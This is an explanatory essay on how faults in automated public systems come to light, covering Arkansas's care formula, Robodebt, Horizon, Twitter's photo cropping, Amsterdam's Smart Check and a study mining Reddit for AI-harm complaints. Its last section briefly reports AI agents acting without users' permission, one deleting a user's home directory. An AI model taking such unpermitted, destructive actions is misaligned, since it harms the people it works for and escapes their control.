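Arkansas pays for carers who help disabled and elderly people at home. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed, but in 2016 the state began using a formula. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, federal officials had approved the new programme, ARChoices, on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018) reports that the formula used about 60 descriptions, symptoms and ailments to sort people into categories,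 each with a set number of hours.

Recipients noticed the problem as soon as they learned their new hours. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices* reports that about 100 people came for help within a year. Most had been receiving at least 40 hours a week and had lost between 20% and 60% of them. These people were not a random sample, since those whose hours increased had little reason to seek legal help, and the state had not released data on who had gained or lost most.

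A state may cut someone's care because it has decided to distribute its money differently, so a cut does not necessarily mean the formula is wrong. To show that it was wrong, someone had to find out how it produced the numbers, and lawyers did this by suing. A 2016 order by the federal judge D. P. Marshall names two of the people whose care the state had reduced, a man with cerebral palsy and a woman with Alzheimer's disease.

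The litigation exposed an implementation fault in the software and flaws in the assessment itself. The software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong hours, mostly too few. One item in the assessment concerned foot problems, and Kevin De Liban, a Legal Aid lawyer, described an assessor who recorded none because the person was an amputee. The answer was literally correct, but it gave the formula no information about the help an amputee needs.

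The experts in charge seem to have missed these faults rather than ignored them. The director of the responsible division and senior members of his staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm. Recipients noticed the failure, and lawyers found its cause by questioning officials under oath.

The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reports that Judge Wendell Griffen barred the use of the formula because the state had not given the public adequate notice, not because the formula was inaccurate. A federal official then said that Arkansas could not go back to letting nurses use their discretion. According to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by advocates who had fought the formula, the next system found 30% of people on the programme ineligible for any care, and many lost their care before they could appeal.

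### A year's income divided by 26

Government experts had identified the fault in Australia's Robodebt scheme before it began. From 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the earnings that benefit recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the department spread the annual figure evenly over the year's fortnights. If the average was higher than a person had reported, the department asked for evidence that they had not under-reported, and demanded money back if they didn't provide it.

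Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. The department's rule gives her an income of

26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000

in every fortnight. She therefore appears to have hidden A$13,000 over the 13 fortnights when she was out of work. The tax record and the arithmetic are both correct, but the rule wrongly assumes that she earned the same amount all year.

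A recipient can detect an inaccurate averaged debt without any training, because she knows when she was working. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that an official inquiry found 431 cases in which a tribunal was not satisfied that averaged debts were accurate, and 114 in which it accepted averaging. The recipients' objection succeeded in 79% of these 545 cases. This doesn't tell us what share of all the debts were wrong, because people with good evidence were probably more likely to appeal. Appeals were also rare. The government later agreed to refund about 470,000 debts, roughly 860 for each of these decisions.

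In January 2017 the journalist Peter Martin wrote that dividing annual wages by 26 overstated people's income during the fortnights when they received benefits. But officials had known this for more than two years. In November 2014 a policy official at the Department of Social Services had advised that averaging did not follow the law, which required the government to assess income fortnight by fortnight. The next month, one of the department's lawyers also advised that debts calculated this way might not be lawful. Another internal document recorded that averaging increased debts by 13%.

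The proposal sent to ministers for approval did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues while preparing the proposal. It found that another had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017 and declared it lawful. The Commission also found that four other people, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, had not acted corruptly.

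Warnings about the fault were therefore overruled, as the ecologists' warning may have been in Cumbria, although the Ombudsman missed the fault. Recipients mainly added evidence of the harm and pressure to stop it. The department stopped relying on averaging only after the Solicitor-General advised in 2019 that aspects of it were unlawful. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

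### Horizon, where the software was wrong

Unlike Robodebt's software, which did what officials had designed it to do, the Horizon accounting system that Britain's Post Office introduced in 1999 did not work as designed. Sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, reported that Horizon showed cash missing when they had taken none. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of them. In 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so many times.

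In 2015, a sub-postmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded the arrival of £8,000 in cash. The screen froze, and the sub-postmaster pressed the key several more times. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, for a total of £32,000, so £24,000 appeared to be missing from the branch.

The sub-postmasters who blamed the computer were right about both the problem and its cause, which was an implementation fault. A Robodebt recipient who blamed a computer error would have been right that the debt was false but wrong about the cause.

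Staff at Fujitsu, which built Horizon, knew about some of the bugs, so experts had not missed them all. But the Post Office told many sub-postmasters that nobody else was having such problems. Each had only their own branch's accounts as evidence until they found one another and sued as a group.

### Twitter's cropped photographs

Twitter users found a real pattern in how the site cropped photographs, but their examples made it look much stronger than it was. Twitter used a model to predict which point in a photograph people would look at first, then cropped the preview around that point. The company said it had tested the model for racial and gender bias before release and found no evidence of either. In September 2020, users posted pictures containing a white face and a Black face, and the preview often showed only the white one. In a widely shared test with photographs of the politicians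 Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama, the preview showed McConnell whichever of them was at the top.

*Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) describes how three Twitter researchers tested the company's cropping model on photographs of celebrities. For each pair of groups, they placed two photographs side by side 10,000 times. The largest difference was between white women and Black men, where the model chose the white woman 63.5% of the time. Overall, Twitter reported that the model departed from equal treatment by 4% in favour of white people and 8% in favour of women. If the 4% is measured from an even split of 50%, the model chose the white person in about 54% of pairs.

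The users were right about the direction of the racial bias, which the company's first test had missed. But their examples made a modest tendency look like a firm rule, partly because people share striking pictures more than dull ones. The model also selects the same face every time it is given the same picture. If two faces score 0.71 and 0.70, it always selects the first, so posting that picture ten times gives no more evidence than posting it once. Yee and colleagues consider this consistency a fault in its own right, because every copy of a popular photograph leaves out the same person.

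One user ran a more careful experiment with 92 pairs of faces on a white background, and the model favoured the Black faces. Most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds, so the model may have been responding to contrast, although the researchers call this explanation speculative. In any case, 92 pairs are too few. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 54% from 50%, a tester needs about

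(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ 0.04² ≈ 1,225

pairs.

Some users also complained that the model focused on women's bodies. In samples of 100 photographs of women and 100 of men, it cropped away from the head in at most three of each, usually towards something like the number on a sports shirt. This is evidence against the complaint, though the samples were small and contained only celebrities.

Users also wanted to choose the crop themselves. This was a preference rather than a reported failure, but it led to a better remedy than adjusting the model, because a model that chose every group equally often would still crop people out of pictures. Yee and colleagues recommended giving users more control, and in 2021 Twitter began to show many photographs uncropped.

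### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, welfare recipients objected to Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications officials should investigate, before the city used it on real applications. The model gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and past benefits. Investigators could then demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

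The city also consulted the Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. Openresearch Amsterdam lists three objections:

- Some of the characteristics, such as year of birth, were discriminatory.
- Processing so much personal data to find a small number of irregular applications was disproportionate. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%.
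- The city was using algorithms on its residents without enough transparency or democratic control.

In response to the first objection, the developers changed the specification by removing age and other characteristics. The second objection was mostly a value judgment about whether catching about 3% of applicants justified profiling everyone. The third was about who should make the decision. None of the three depended on finding an error in the model's predictions, and better predictions would not have resolved the last two. The project's manager said the council had "too much emotion" about the benefits system ever to support the plan, which may be true but doesn't address the council's arguments.

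Meanwhile, the developers decided that a fair model would wrongly flag the same share of all applicants in each group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows that which group the model appeared to be biased against depended on that definition. The first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, so by that definition it was biased against non-Dutch people. But among the applicants it flagged, it was wrong about 33.3% of the non-Dutch and 39.6% of the Dutch, which suggests bias against Dutch people.

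The developers then adjusted the training data to reduce the bias by nationality. The table uses their definition of fairness.

| Who chose the applications | Groups more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before Smart Check | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model | Men (by 14%), non-Dutch nationals (by 30%) and non-Western nationals (nearly twice as often) |
| Adjusted model, in tests | Men, with little difference between Western and non-Western nationals |
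| Adjusted model, in the 2023 pilot | Women (by 22%) and Dutch nationals |

Chance may partly explain the reversal in the pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 applications. If half came from women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean about 98 women wrongly flagged, compared with 80 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. This fits Openresearch Amsterdam's report that the city's final bias analysis was inconclusive.

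The sources disagree about whether the model worked. Openresearch Amsterdam says it appeared to do better than the old method and led to fewer false accusations. Lighthouse Reports, using results supplied by the city, found that the model mainly increased the number of investigations and was hardly better at choosing them. It also identified a likely cause, which welfare recipients could hardly have noticed: more than half of the cases in the training data had merited investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

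The official in charge ended the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the council, said its opposition was based partly on this risk. The council was right to expect trouble, but it had not predicted which groups the model would treat unfairly. The city's own analysts detected and measured each bias. The experts were also divided. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights specialist who advised the city, wanted it to stop too, and warned that correcting one bias could create others. Lighthouse Reports confirmed that the adjustment had made the model less fair to parents.

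The city had listed equal treatment as one of the pilot's advantages in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. When the pilot ended, the city went back to its caseworkers, whose choices it had also found to be biased. Van der Vliet said the council, which was discontinued in 2024, had always maintained that the old process was discriminatory.

### Why complaints come late, and from whom

Most people can't complain about a rule until it has affected them. They must then realise that their problem came from a rule and not from bad luck or their own mistake, find someone who can change the rule, and have the time and health to persist. Each step delays complaints and excludes some people.

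Robodebt shows how badly complaints can underrepresent the people a system harms. Officials defended averaging by saying they used it only when a recipient did not provide detailed information. The rule therefore applied mainly to people who had not answered a letter or could not find old payslips, and such people are also less likely to appeal. Victoria Legal Aid points out that recipients had to disprove the debts. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices and so could not testify themselves.

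A state lawmaker was among the people whose care hours Arkansas cut. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reports that he criticised the formula at a hearing and said afterwards that it had affected some others more than him. Twitter's users could show their evidence to millions of people, and the company published its analysis within eight months, while the sub-postmasters waited about 20 years for their judgment.

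A small number of complaints is poor evidence that a system works. An agency can learn more by checking a random sample of decisions, including those that nobody has disputed. If Australian officials had picked 100 unanswered debt letters and obtained the payslips from employers, they would soon have seen how often income averaging gave the wrong figure.

Agencies can also make better use of the complaints they receive. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended consulting advocacy groups before changes to the benefits system, and listening to front-line staff. It also wanted officials to report significant tribunal decisions to senior staff, so that the department would not treat each successful appeal as an isolated case.

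### Half a million posts about AI

Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, tried to find complaints sooner by looking where people already post them. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, they used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The model selected about 575,000 posts about harms from AI, which the researchers used to build a list of 12 categories and 47 subcategories.

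The Reddit list fully covered 13 of the 24 kinds of risk on an expert list, partly covered eight and omitted three, including the concentration of power. It also contained harms that the expert list did not name, such as unfair pay algorithms for delivery drivers and grief when a company discontinues an AI companion. Some of these are narrower versions of risks that experts already recognise rather than new discoveries, but a developer can do more about a specific complaint than about a heading such as "discrimination".

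The method can also reveal new problems quickly. Posts about AI agents acting without permission rose steeply in early 2026, soon after such agents became widely available. One user returned to find an agent had deleted their home directory.

The number of posts is a poor guide to the amount of harm. The largest category, with 45% of the posts, was user frustration, much of it about routine inconveniences. When the researchers checked 100 of the model's decisions, only 70% of the posts it had selected were about harms from AI. About one in 50 of the posts it had rejected should have been selected. The model rejected more than five million posts, so at that rate it would have missed about 100,000, although a check this small gives only a rough estimate. The researchers also did not verify that the events people described had happened.

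The model condensed the posts into about 43,000 topics, and the researchers built their list from the 20,000 that appeared most often. Their list, like OpenAI's shorter list of criteria, may therefore omit complaints that only a few people raised.

Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. They chose the 1,000 forums with the highest share of posts about AI harms, and excluded posts that did not explicitly mention an AI tool. But people harmed by an automated decision often don't know that a computer made it. Rowe and colleagues would have excluded a post from an elderly woman in Arkansas who wrote only that the state had cut her care and that her nurse couldn't explain why.
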